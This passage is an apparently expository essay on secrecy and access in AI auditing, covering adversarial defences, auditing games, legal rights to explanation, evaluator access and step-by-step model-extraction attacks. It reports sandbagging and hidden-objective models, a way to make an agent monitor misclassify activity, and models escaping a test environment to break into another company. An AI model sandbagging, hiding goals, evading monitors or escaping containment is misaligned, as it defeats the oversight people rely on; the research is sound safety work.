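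Many of Raff and colleagues' remedies have little to do with the model. A company can require a credit card to sign up, or retrain its model every quarter so that old attacks stop working. It can also check a random sample of decisions by hand, which puts a rough upper limit on how common attacks could be. In one case, criminals used stolen photographs and deepfakes to get past face recognition at a Chinese government tax office and obtained $77 million with fraudulent invoices. Raff and colleagues would have had people register in person and sign invoices with a cryptographic key. This is consistent with Kerckhoffs's principle, since the key is replaceable and the method can be public.

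They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models go into other companies' products. They also think Cylance had few options other than a more robust model, since anyone could buy the product and take it apart. They expect attackers to turn to adversarial examples as companies close off easier routes, so even an average company should plan for robustness in the long run.

### What one hidden fact is worth

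Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured the value of hiding whether an image classifier has been defended against adversarial examples. Their attacker cannot query the target or see inside it, and so relies on attacks that transfer from a substitute model. The attacker must choose whether to use a defended or an undefended substitute.

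Fenaux and colleagues tested nine such attacks using 181 models, 18 of them as substitutes and the rest as targets. The pictures came from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 categories. The attacks could change each colour value by at most 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of pictures the targets misclassified, averaged over the nine attacks, with the increase over the rate without an attack in brackets.

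| Pictures | Attacker's substitute | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Undefended | 77.4 (+71.4) | 14.8 (+2.5) |
| CIFAR-10 | Defended | 25.3 (+19.3) | 20.4 (+8.1) |
| ImageNet | Undefended | 57.4 (+33.3) | 30.0 (+1.7) |
| ImageNet | Defended | 31.3 (+7.1) | 32.3 (+4.0) |

On average, attackers did better when the substitute model matched the target. A defended substitute more than doubled the damage to defended targets, even when the two models used different defences. An attacker would therefore benefit from knowing whether the target is defended.

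Fenaux and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from knowing the defender's choice by comparing two games. In the simultaneous game, neither side sees the other's choice. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by switching alone. A strategy may involve choosing at random with fixed odds. In the disclosed game, called a Stackelberg game after the economist, the defender chooses first and the attacker sees the choice. The attacker's gain is the number of extra errors in the disclosed game compared with the simultaneous one.

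They solved the games separately for each attack. A simpler calculation, which is not in their paper, uses the averaged ImageNet figures. In the disclosed game, the attacker would match either choice of model, so an undefended target would get 57.4% of pictures wrong and a defended one 32.3%. The defender therefore picks the defended model.

In the simultaneous game, always defending isn't quite the best plan. If the attacker expects it and uses a defended substitute, the defender could switch to an undefended model and get only 31.3% wrong. But if the defender always did that, the attacker would switch too, and errors would jump to 57.4%. Both sides have to mix. The defender uses an undefended model with a probability q that makes the attacker's two options equally good:

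$$57.4q + 30.0(1-q) = 31.3q + 32.3(1-q)$$

This gives q ≈ 0.08 and an error rate of about 32.2%. Concealment therefore lowers the error rate by less than 0.1 percentage point, or about eight pictures in 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the averaged figures show no reduction, because a defended target does better against either substitute, so the defender has no reason to mix.

Defending the ImageNet model matters far more than hiding the defence. Against an attacker who knows everything about the choice, defending it cuts errors from 57.4% to 32.3%. But defended ImageNet models were less accurate on unaltered pictures, averaging 71.7% compared with 75.8% for undefended ones. By Raff and colleagues' formula, with all errors weighted equally, the defence would be worthwhile only if attacks made up more than about 5% of inputs. The accuracy comparison is rough because the two groups contain different designs.

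The small saving in the simultaneous game comes from unpredictability. The defender could publish the 8% figure and lose nothing, as long as the attacker couldn't tell which model would handle the next picture. The secret is then the random choice of model for each picture, which Carlini and colleagues already allow a defender to keep secret.

Fenaux and colleagues examined nine attacks individually and found that disclosure helped the attacker in five of them on CIFAR-10, by an average of 0.46 points, and in six on ImageNet, by an average of 0.33. Disclosure made no difference in the other attacks, so the averages across all nine are about 0.25 and 0.22 points. The largest effect was 1.04 points. When the attacker could choose the best of the nine attacks, as a real attacker would, disclosure gave no advantage on CIFAR-10 and an advantage of 0.18 points on ImageNet.

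These results support the claim that hiding a defence can help, but the effect is small. The setup also partly guaranteed its direction, because a defender who must announce one fixed choice can never do better than one who may keep it secret or choose at random. Concealment would help more against an attacker who guesses badly. An attacker who wrongly assumed that a defended target was undefended would cause 2.3 points less damage on ImageNet and 5.6 less on CIFAR-10. Such mistakes are plausible, since researchers who benchmarked these attacks had long used only undefended substitutes. However, an attacker who can submit two pictures can try one made with each kind of substitute.

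The experiment covers only whether a defence exists. The target's weights stay hidden in both games, so the results cannot show how much hiding them helps. Fenaux and colleagues assume that keeping a model secret prevents attacks that need full access, and that query limits stop most of the others, but test neither assumption.

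## The view that secrecy handicaps the people who check a model

Query limits and monitoring restrict anyone whose queries look unusual, and an honest auditor's queries look much like an attacker's. An attacker can open more accounts under false names or break in, as the intruders at Fireworks AI did, but a researcher who wants to publish can do neither. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) mentions proposals to protect good-faith evaluators from legal retaliation and account suspension. Critics of concealment conclude that it mainly hurts auditors, outside researchers and people whose loans or jobs depend on a model's output, because a determined attacker will get around it.

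Auditors also have a harder task than attackers. An attacker needs only one input that fools the model, but an auditor who calls the model safe is making a claim about inputs nobody has tried.

Suppose an auditor wants to know how much someone can change the toy network's picture, (0.6, 0.4), before the label changes. An auditor who has the weights can work this out with a short calculation. Car leads truck by 0.2, and shifting each pixel by up to ε can reduce that lead by at most (13 + 19)ε. So no shift smaller than 0.2/32, or 0.00625, can turn "car" into "truck". (Carrot is too far behind to matter, and both hidden neurons stay above zero throughout.) The result covers every picture in that range. An auditor who sees only labels could try a thousand of those pictures, get "car" every time, and still not know whether another one would get a different label.

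Casper and colleagues point out that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a hidden system without further assumptions. They concede that thoroughly analyzing how a large network works is still an open challenge. For now, full access mainly helps auditors by giving them more ways to look for failures.

### Tests that queries do not allow

Casper and colleagues list the tests that each kind of access allows. Activations, in the fourth row, are the values inside a network as it runs, such as the 1.4 and 1.0 in the toy network's hidden layer.

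| What the auditor has | Tests this adds |
|---|---|
| Queries | Standard test sets; hand-written attacks; attacks transferred from other models; searches that need no gradient |
| Token probabilities | Attacks guided by those probabilities |
| Gradients | Attacks that follow the gradient, alone or combined with other methods |
| Weights and activations | Attacks on the model's internal values; study of its internal mechanisms |
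| The ability to train the model further | Searches for dormant abilities |
| Code, training data and company documents | Checks on the data, the development methods and the company's own tests |

Many query-only attacks use gradients indirectly. For example, researchers produced some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by computing gradients on an open model and then trying the resulting prompts on the closed ones. This supports the critics' claim that attackers find ways around secrecy. An auditor can use the same method but learns less from it, because a model that resists a transferred attack may still be vulnerable to one designed for that model.

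Activations, the values a model computes internally, help auditors find out what information a model holds. Casper and colleagues give the example of sycophancy, a language model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor might worry that a model answers differently once a user mentions being conservative or liberal. The auditor can compare many pairs of answers, or, with access to activations, train a simple classifier to guess the user's politics from them. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model won't adjust its answers to the user's politics than finding no difference between the answers.

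Further training can bring out abilities that a developer tried to remove. Several research groups have found that training a language model on a small number of harmful examples can undo most of its safety training. An auditor who can only send queries may therefore report that a model refuses dangerous requests and miss how easily someone with the weights could train it to comply.

Unlike the other rows, the last row of the table lists information that even the complete weights don't provide. Researchers who searched widely used training datasets found sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. A company's records can also show that it knew about a problem and released the model anyway.

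*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) is more favourable to queries. It treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit and leaves open when an auditor needs more. Queries work on any kind of model and carry less risk than stronger forms of access, and their results describe the system people will use. Google went further when it lobbied the European Union in 2021, claiming there would always be better ways to check an AI system than access to its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call that claim unsubstantiated.

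The argument that query results match real use is good for a credit model, which cannot distinguish an audit from an application. It is weaker for current language models, which can behave differently under evaluation, as Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*.

### Looking for flaws that someone planted

Researchers can compare kinds of access by planting a flaw in a model and seeing who finds it. In an auditing game, one team trains the model and another investigates it without knowing the flaw. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes the game's target as a language model with a hidden reward-hacking objective, meaning that it aimed for high scores in training by exploiting flaws in the scoring. Marks and colleagues had also trained the model to conceal this objective. Three of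 the four teams of human auditors found it. This shows that people can uncover a concealed goal, but one model and four teams are too few for us to tell how much each kind of access contributed.

Taylor and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, gave auditors the harder problem of detecting sandbagging, in which a model hides its true abilities during a test. One team trained five language models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team could give them strange habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

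In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours. They could read transcripts, send any prompts they liked and use probes, which are simple classifiers trained here to detect deception from a model's activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. Coin tosses would have got two or three right on average. In the second phase, they had another 80 hours and could train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still got only two models right.

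The methods based on queries failed largely because the first team had trained the sandbaggers to imitate a weaker model. Probes did better and correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but the honest models' odd behavior also triggered them. Training a model on one correct answer to a test question was the most useful method, and it restored the full abilities of both sandbaggers. It sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. That ambiguity is acceptable if an auditor only needs to know how capable a model is.

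This result supports the view of Casper and colleagues, since the best method needed more access than queries alone. But the game had only one team of auditors. Taylor and colleagues also warn that password-locked models may be easier to restore to full performance than models that sandbag on their own.

*AuditBench* supports the opposite conclusion. Sheshadri and colleagues chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They trained each behaviour into one model with example conversations and into another with invented documents that described the behaviour. They then made two versions of each model, using a weaker and a stronger method to train it not to confess, for 56 models in all. The auditor, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools and ended each run with ten guesses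 about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them used the target model's internals. All three used a helper model to write many varied prompts. One had the target continue raw text outside the usual chat format, another had it write the user's messages, and the third supplied the opening words of the target's answers.

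One model gave Anthropic researchers nothing but praise, and an auditor discovered this by asking the model to write the user's messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the auditor then checked how it treated people from other companies. With this tool, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the tools that used the model's internals helped.

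Five of the tool sets used the models' internals. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models trained with documents and the weaker method against confessing. They made almost no difference on models trained with conversations and the same method, and they lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 points on models that received the stronger training. Across all four kinds of model, the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

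These results don't show that an auditor needs only a chat window. An ordinary chat user can't remove the chat format or write the opening of the model's answer, so a company would have to give auditors those options. The auditor also used some tools badly. In one case, a tool that reads internals pointed to programming contests, which was close to the hidden behaviour, cheating on coding tests, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. None of the 13 sets included gradients, further training or the training data. *AuditBench* is good evidence that some popular tools for reading activations give an automated auditor little extra help, but it did not test the method that worked best on sandbagging.

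### When the person affected asks why

Someone whom a model has turned down usually has even less access to it than an auditor. The main European ruling on this is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, whom the court calls CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, it said that a trade secret protected it from having to tell her more than it already had.

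The company had told her little of use. It said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and it sent her a score that suggested very good credit. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that it had. CK sued again. An expert appointed by the second court thought she should get the formula, her value for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated under the same rule over twelve months, so that she could check this information.

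The CJEU held, more narrowly, that EU data protection law entitles a person to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. The company must give this explanation concisely and in plain terms, so neither a complex formula nor a full description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

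The court treated a formula as an inadequate explanation, in effect distinguishing secrecy from inscrutability. Publishing the formula would end the secrecy, but CK might still not understand it. The court also held that a system's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. An owner can therefore comply while keeping much of a model secret, although explanations can reveal something about how the model works.

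If a company believes that the explanation would expose a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the CJEU ruled that EU law doesn't permit such a blanket rule. This is a sensible compromise. CK's case shows why someone other than the company has to see the secret, because she couldn't check whether the explanation was true, and the score she received contradicted the decision. But the process was slow, and the CJEU's answer came more than five years after the first Austrian judgment.

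### Examiners can leak too

The obvious objection to giving examiners access is that any of them might leak the model or have their laptop hacked. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), Charnock, Williams and colleagues note that remote testing often means sending login credentials over the internet, and that an attacker who stole them could potentially copy the weights or remove safety controls. In an earlier paper, Charnock and colleagues also worried that examiners who work for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

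One reply is to give auditors de facto white-box access, in which the weights never leave the owner's servers. In one version that Casper and colleagues describe, auditors develop their tests on a mock model and the owner then runs them on the real one. The owner still has to monitor the results, because they can reveal the weights. If an auditor of the toy network learned that the first pixel, at 0.6, had added 1.8 to the first hidden neuron, they could divide 1.8 by 0.6 to get the weight, 3. Enough such results would let someone rebuild the model. Casper and colleagues consider it an open research problem to design a secure interface that is flexible enough for auditors.

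Another option is to bring the examiners to the model. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. When the European Central Bank inspects a bank, its staff work in a lockable room with read-only access to the bank's systems. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest similar rules for AI companies, including company-owned devices, escorts and checks on any notes that leave the building. They also suggest a waiting period before an examiner can join a competitor. US law already makes some senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work with a bank they supervised. AI companies regularly hire each other's researchers, so an examiner under these rules could plausibly be less of a risk than an employee. But AI companies have not admitted examiners for long enough to show how often examiners leak information.

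A company can also limit access to what the job requires. Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access. Query access and minimal information might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. A significant jump in abilities would call for partial access and substantial information, and a model far beyond its predecessors would call for full access. They tied the levels to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without defining the term. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) instead sorts information by sensitivity. Examiners would face few restrictions on ordinary corporate documents but would see technical secrets only in a controlled room, for a limited time and while monitored.

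### What companies allowed in 2025 and 2026

In January 2026, *Frontier AI Auditing* reported that outside access was still often limited to queries and depended on the developer's discretion. It said that some evaluators had got deeper access, including government testers in the US and Britain and the non-profits METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI had let Apollo read the hidden reasoning traces of two 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini, but limited how many it could request.

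In 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* than evaluators had received in earlier projects. In March, a METR employee also spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues report that METR found that changing one software setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity, making that activity much less likely to be monitored. Querying the model or inspecting its weights would not have revealed this, because the fault was in the software around the model.

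That summer, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from the research groups METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They could not query the model or directly examine the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this problem, since it arose much earlier in development.

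In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work on those terms. The company said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it would show evaluators the evidence and let them report their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-person team uses company equipment in Anthropic's offices, and Anthropic can require it to redact some sensitive findings. Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend that a company's right to redact be narrow, and that evaluators say whether a redaction affects their conclusions. Without that, readers can't tell whether a company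 redacted something to protect a secret or to avoid embarrassment.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the agreements fell short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

These arrangements are mostly voluntary. An Illinois law, SB 315, goes further than the EU's code by requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the auditor checks whether the company complies with the law and need not examine the model's internals. Researchers without an invitation still depend on models that anyone can download. Both the sandbagging game and the main *AuditBench* experiments used Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3, even though Anthropic employees worked on both.

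## Whether queries can recover a model's exact weights

Hiding the weights of the simplest models doesn't keep them secret, because the models' answers reveal them. Each answer gives an equation in which the weights are the unknowns, and an attacker who collects enough equations can solve for them.

### Solving for a simple model

Logistic regression is a common way to predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a borrower will repay. The model multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the bias, and converts the total into a probability:

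$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b)}}$$

Suppose an outsider sends a hidden model the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) and gets back the probabilities 0.269, 0.5 and 0.119. The outsider can reverse the last step of the calculation, because the total behind a probability p is the logarithm of p/(1 − p). The three totals are therefore −1, 0 and −2. When both inputs are zero, only the bias is left, so b = −1. Changing the first input to 1 raises the total by 1, and changing the second to 1 lowers it by 1, so the weights are 1 and −1. The outsider has now recovered the whole model with three queries, and a model with d inputs takes d + 1 queries.

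In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tried this on models with up to 112 inputs. They needed 41 queries on average, and the copies' probabilities were within a billionth of the originals'. At Google's minimum price at the time, 50 cents per thousand queries, a copy would have cost less than 10 cents. The size of the training set doesn't affect the cost.

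Tramèr and colleagues also trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two companies that hosted models for customers, and copied them through the ordinary interface. Copying one Amazon model took 650 queries and 70 seconds. BigML used decision trees, which pass each input through a series of tests and so give an attacker no equations to solve. But BigML returned a confidence value with every answer, which helped identify the path an input had taken. By varying the inputs and watching for changes in that value, the researchers mapped one tree in 1,150 queries and another in 4,013. The copies matched the originals on every test input.

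If an owner hides the probabilities and returns only labels, the attacker can still search for the points where the label changes, halving the search interval with each query. In the small example, these points lie on the line x₁ − x₂ = 1, which gives the weights up to a common multiple. For models with several classes, attacks using only labels took up to 100 times as many queries to match the target on more than 99% of inputs. The average attack on a multi-class regression with probabilities had taken 260 queries, so a hundredfold increase would raise the cost from 13 cents to $13.

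A copy can also expose people in the training data. An earlier attack could reconstruct a recognisable face from a face-recognition model, but it needed about 20,600 queries per person, or some 800,000 for all 40 people the model could recognise. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to make a close copy, then ran the attack on the copy without querying the original again. The faces looked the same as those the attack produced from the original model's weights.

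The weights of networks with a hidden layer are harder to recover because their equations have no direct solution. Tramèr and colleagues instead adjusted a copy gradually until its probabilities fitted the original's answers, much as one trains a network. For a network with 20 hidden neurons and 2,225 parameters, 11,125 queries produced a copy that agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs. But this kind of fitting can settle on the wrong weights even when the copy's answers are nearly right.

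### How bends reveal a network's weights

Exact recovery is possible for networks built from ReLU neurons because of how these neurons switch on and off. A ReLU neuron is off when its output is zero and on when it passes its total through unchanged. As long as no neuron switches, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output changes at a steady rate as an input rises. When a neuron switches, the rate changes abruptly, and a graph of the output bends.

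Suppose the owner of the toy network that sorts pictures into cars, trucks and carrots returns the exact car score. The attacker holds the second pixel at 0.6 and raises the first from 0 to 1. The score is x₁ − 2.4 at the start and 7x₁ − 3.6 at the end, and the attacker can find both lines with two closely spaced queries at each end. The lines meet at x₁ = 0.2, so the attacker checks the score there. If it is −2.2, the value of both lines at that point, there is probably only one bend in between. Otherwise there are more, and the attacker searches shorter stretches.

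Next the attacker measures the gradient on each side of the bend at (0.2, 0.6). It is (7, −6) where the first hidden neuron is on and (1, −4) where it is off. Subtracting one from the other cancels everything that passes through the second neuron and leaves (6, −2). The first neuron's weights are 3 and −1, and the result is double that because the neuron feeds the car score through a weight of 2. The attacker doesn't know about the 2, but does now know that the neuron's weights are in the ratio 3 to −1. (An owner who published gradients as explanations would save the attacker most of these queries.)

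The bend doesn't show which side of it the neuron is active on. The functions max(0, t) and max(0, −t) bend by the same amount at zero, so the weights could equally be in the ratio −3 to 1. To find the active side, the attacker first works out the second neuron's weights up to scale from its own bend, at (0.4, 0.1) for instance. The attacker then looks for a step that changes the first neuron's total but not the second's, such as adding (0.04, 0.01) to the input. From the bend at (0.2, 0.6), that step raises the car score by 0.22, and the opposite step has no effect. An inactive neuron outputs zero even when its total changes slightly, so the first neuron must be active where 3x₁ − x₂ is positive. The output weights then follow from ordinary linear equations.

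For deeper networks, the attacker recovers the first layer, calculates its output for any input, and then attacks the rest as a network with one layer fewer. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, made this work in practice. Bends from every layer appear together, so they ran the first-layer calculation on all of them. Two bends from the same first-layer neuron give the same ratios, while bends from deeper layers give ratios that don't repeat and can be discarded. In deeper layers, about half the neurons feeding a given neuron are off at any one bend, so that bend doesn't reveal the weights attached to them, and the attacker has to combine partial results from several bends. Small errors also grow from layer to layer. An error of one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, enough to prevent recovery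 of the third, so they refined each layer before moving on.

The table lists some of their results. The last column gives an upper limit on how far the copy's output could be from the original's on any input in the tested range.

| Neurons in each hidden layer | Parameters | Queries | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10, 10 | 210 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
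| 20, 10, 10 | 1,110 | 230,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 40, 20 | 4,020 | 370,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The attack on the largest network, which recognized handwritten digits, took less than an hour. At Google's 2016 price, the 3 million queries would have cost about $1,500.

Carlini and colleagues compared the attack to breaking a cipher by choosing messages and studying the encrypted results. Cryptographers needed decades to design ciphers that withstand this. People build neural networks to be accurate, without considering such attacks, so it would have been surprising if the networks had resisted them.

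### What no query can reveal

Even a perfect attack leaves some things about the original weights unknown. No attacker can determine the scale of each neuron's weights, even in the toy network. *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) lists three changes besides rescaling that leave every output the same: reordering the neurons within a layer, merging two identical neurons, and removing a neuron that the next layer ignores.

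This does not make the copy less useful to a thief. The copy is still functionally equivalent to the original and has the same gradients with respect to the picture, so an adversarial example for one fools the other.

The symmetries matter more to an owner who wants to prove that someone stole a model, since the copy's weights may look quite different from the original's. To measure their errors, Carlini and colleagues first had to match up the neurons and rescale them. On some networks the matching failed even though the copy's outputs were almost identical to the original's, so they suspected there were further symmetries nobody had listed.

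### The problem of signs

The 2020 attack could find a neuron's sign by changing that neuron's total and no other, but only in layers that were small compared with the freedom the attacker had over their inputs. For wider layers, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs. This work grows exponentially, doubling with each extra neuron, and a layer of 256 neurons has 2²⁵⁶ combinations, far too many for any computer to try.

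Canales-Martínez and colleagues replaced this search with a polynomial method, meaning that the work required grows only as a fixed power of the number of neurons. At a bend, the attacker takes the small step that changes the target neuron's total as much as possible and other totals much less, then takes the same step in the opposite direction. The output usually changes more on the side where the neuron is on, but the other neurons' changes can cancel the target's, so the attacker repeats the test at 200 bends and uses the majority result. This takes three queries per bend, or 600 per neuron.

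They tested the method on a network with eight hidden layers and 1.25 million parameters, trained on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. With separate techniques for the first and last hidden layers, the method found all 2,048 signs in 32 minutes on a 256-core computer. This removed the worst obstacle to extracting a network of that size, but the experiment started from weights that were already correct except for their signs, so it did not extract the network from queries alone.

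### Working from labels alone

All these attacks need precise scores, but owners can return less detail. Showing only the few highest scores seems to give little protection. *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks* (2025) studied networks whose neurons shrink negative totals instead of setting them to zero. It found that an attack using only the top scores still had polynomial complexity, and that the number of scores shown made no significant difference. Returning only a label is a bigger obstacle, because the attacker can no longer see where the output bends.

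But the border between two labels also bends. In a network with three inputs that answers "cat" or "dog", the border is a surface that folds where a neuron switches and is flat everywhere else. All the inputs at which a given first-layer neuron switches form a plane, and the fold is a line in that plane. Many planes contain the same line, so finding the plane takes two folds in different directions, both made by the same neuron. The plane's tilt then gives the neuron's weights up to scale and sign.

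Carlini, Chávez-Saab and colleagues (2024), in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting*, presented a label-only attack that runs in polynomial time. The attacker starts with two inputs that get different labels, finds the border between them, and follows it until it bends. After collecting many bends, the attacker groups those caused by the same neuron. They reported extracting all 935,370 parameters of a CIFAR-10 network with 832 hidden neurons, whereas the earlier label-only attack had handled at most four.

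The experiments behind that result were not fully black-box. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026) reports that the sign tests on trained models used the true weights to calculate the border's direction and took the moments when neurons switched from inside the network. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same of the step that recovers weights up to scale. It also quotes the original team's acknowledgement that its timings left out the grouping of folds, which would have taken weeks. The experiments show that the calculation works with accurate measurements, but an outsider would have to get those measurements from labels.

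Chen and colleagues found a much faster way to group folds. On the first layer of a network with the same design, they estimated that the original method would need about 94 years on their computer, while theirs took 6.4 hours. They then attacked a smaller digit-reading network, with 64 neurons in each of four hidden layers, using only labels. The first layer took about 21 million queries and the second about 1.8 billion. They stopped on the third after 4.9 billion queries, having recovered 26 of its 64 neurons, still without their signs. At Google's 2016 price, the queries for the second layer's 4,160 parameters alone would have cost about $900,000.

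### Neurons that never switch

The attack also assumes that the attacker can find bends for every neuron. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2025) reports experiments on accurate trained networks in which some neurons stayed on, or stayed off, through a great many queries. A neuron that is always off doesn't affect the attack, because it contributes nothing to the output. But a single neuron that is always on can stop the attack. It makes no bends, yet its output still feeds the next layer, so an attacker who misses it tries to solve for that layer with one input missing.

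Switching some neurons in deeper layers took exponentially more queries, so Ito and colleagues concluded that the attack is not always polynomial after all. Earlier researchers had known about these neurons but thought them rare or harmless. Canales-Martínez and colleagues, for example, expected the next layer's recovered weights to absorb them, and found no always-on neurons in their trained networks.

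Ito and colleagues also proposed getting round the problem by working out the missing weights from bends in the next layer. The resulting copy may be wrong on inputs that would switch the neuron, but such inputs are very unlikely to come up by chance, since an attacker can't find them.

In September 2026, the same three researchers reported what they believe is the first fully black-box extraction of trained deep networks from labels. Their method for determining signs compares angles at folds the attacker has already collected, so this step usually needs no further queries. On a network with five hidden layers of 128 neurons each, the method got 506 of 510 signs right in the last four layers, excluding neurons that never switch. The complete attack worked on much smaller networks, with 16 neurons in each of four or six hidden layers, trained on handwritten digits or small pictures of clothes.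 Ito and colleagues recovered every neuron except those that were always or almost always off, and the copies gave the same label as the originals on over 98% of 100,000 test inputs.

Those inputs were random numbers, so the figure doesn't directly show how well the copies would match the originals on real digits or clothes. Agreement on labels is also weak evidence about weights. The toy network, for example, never outputs "carrot", because the car score is always at least as high, and it outputs "car" whenever 13x₁ is greater than 19x₂. A one-line rule would therefore match its label on every picture, and nobody could work out its ten weights from those labels.

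Biswas, Ojha and colleagues (2026), in *Extraction meets Distillation*, saw a similar result in experiments where the attacker had help from the victim's internals. When they stopped using the true weights to find signs, more signs came out wrong, yet the finished copies still agreed closely with the originals. Agreement ranged from 98.9% to 99.9% on the two smallest networks they tried, but fell to 56% and 58% on two CIFAR-10 networks, even with help from the internals. They also point out that labels can never completely determine the output layer, because doubling all the scores, or adding the same amount to each, changes no label.

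### Recovering the architecture too

Most extraction attacks assume that the attacker knows the architecture. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) removed that assumption for convolutional networks, which are widely used on images. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image, so each neuron's output depends on only one patch. Many of these networks then shrink the result by pooling, which replaces each small window of values with their maximum or average.

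This structure shows up in the weights that existing attacks recover. If a neuron's weights are zero outside a five-by-five block of pixels, the kernel is five by five. If the next neuron's block sits two pixels along, the kernel moves two pixels at a time. The same numbers recur wherever the layer uses the same kernel, which lets the attacker count the kernels and see how the layer treats the picture's edges. The output also bends where pooling switches from one neuron to its neighbour, and the weights recovered there are the difference between two shifted copies of the kernel. The attacker can work out the pooling window from these weights.

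Liu and colleagues recovered the exact architecture of every model they tested, both from scores and from labels, with only a few extra queries. Keeping the architecture secret would therefore have added little protection for these models, but they were the small networks that earlier attacks had used. One network of this kind is LeNet-5, which was built in the 1990s to recognize digits. Chen and colleagues needed 2.1 billion queries to recover the roughly 2,550 kernel weights in its convolutional layers from labels. An earlier attack that used scores needed about 164 million.

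### The distance to a commercial model

The attacks depend on conditions that few commercial services meet. The attacker must be able to send any numbers as input, including values far outside the normal range and pairs that differ by a tiny amount. An ordinary image file doesn't allow this because each colour value has only 256 possible levels. A language model takes tokens from a fixed list, so an attacker can't change its input by a tiny amount. The attacks that use scores also need them to be accurate to many decimal places. The experiments typically ran the target in 64-bit arithmetic, whereas companies usually run large models at 16 bits or fewer. Carlini and colleagues said in 2020 that adding noise to the calculation would easily break their attack.

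Canales-Martínez and colleagues note that their method doesn't work on smooth activation functions, which lack the abrupt bends it detects. Many large language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU.

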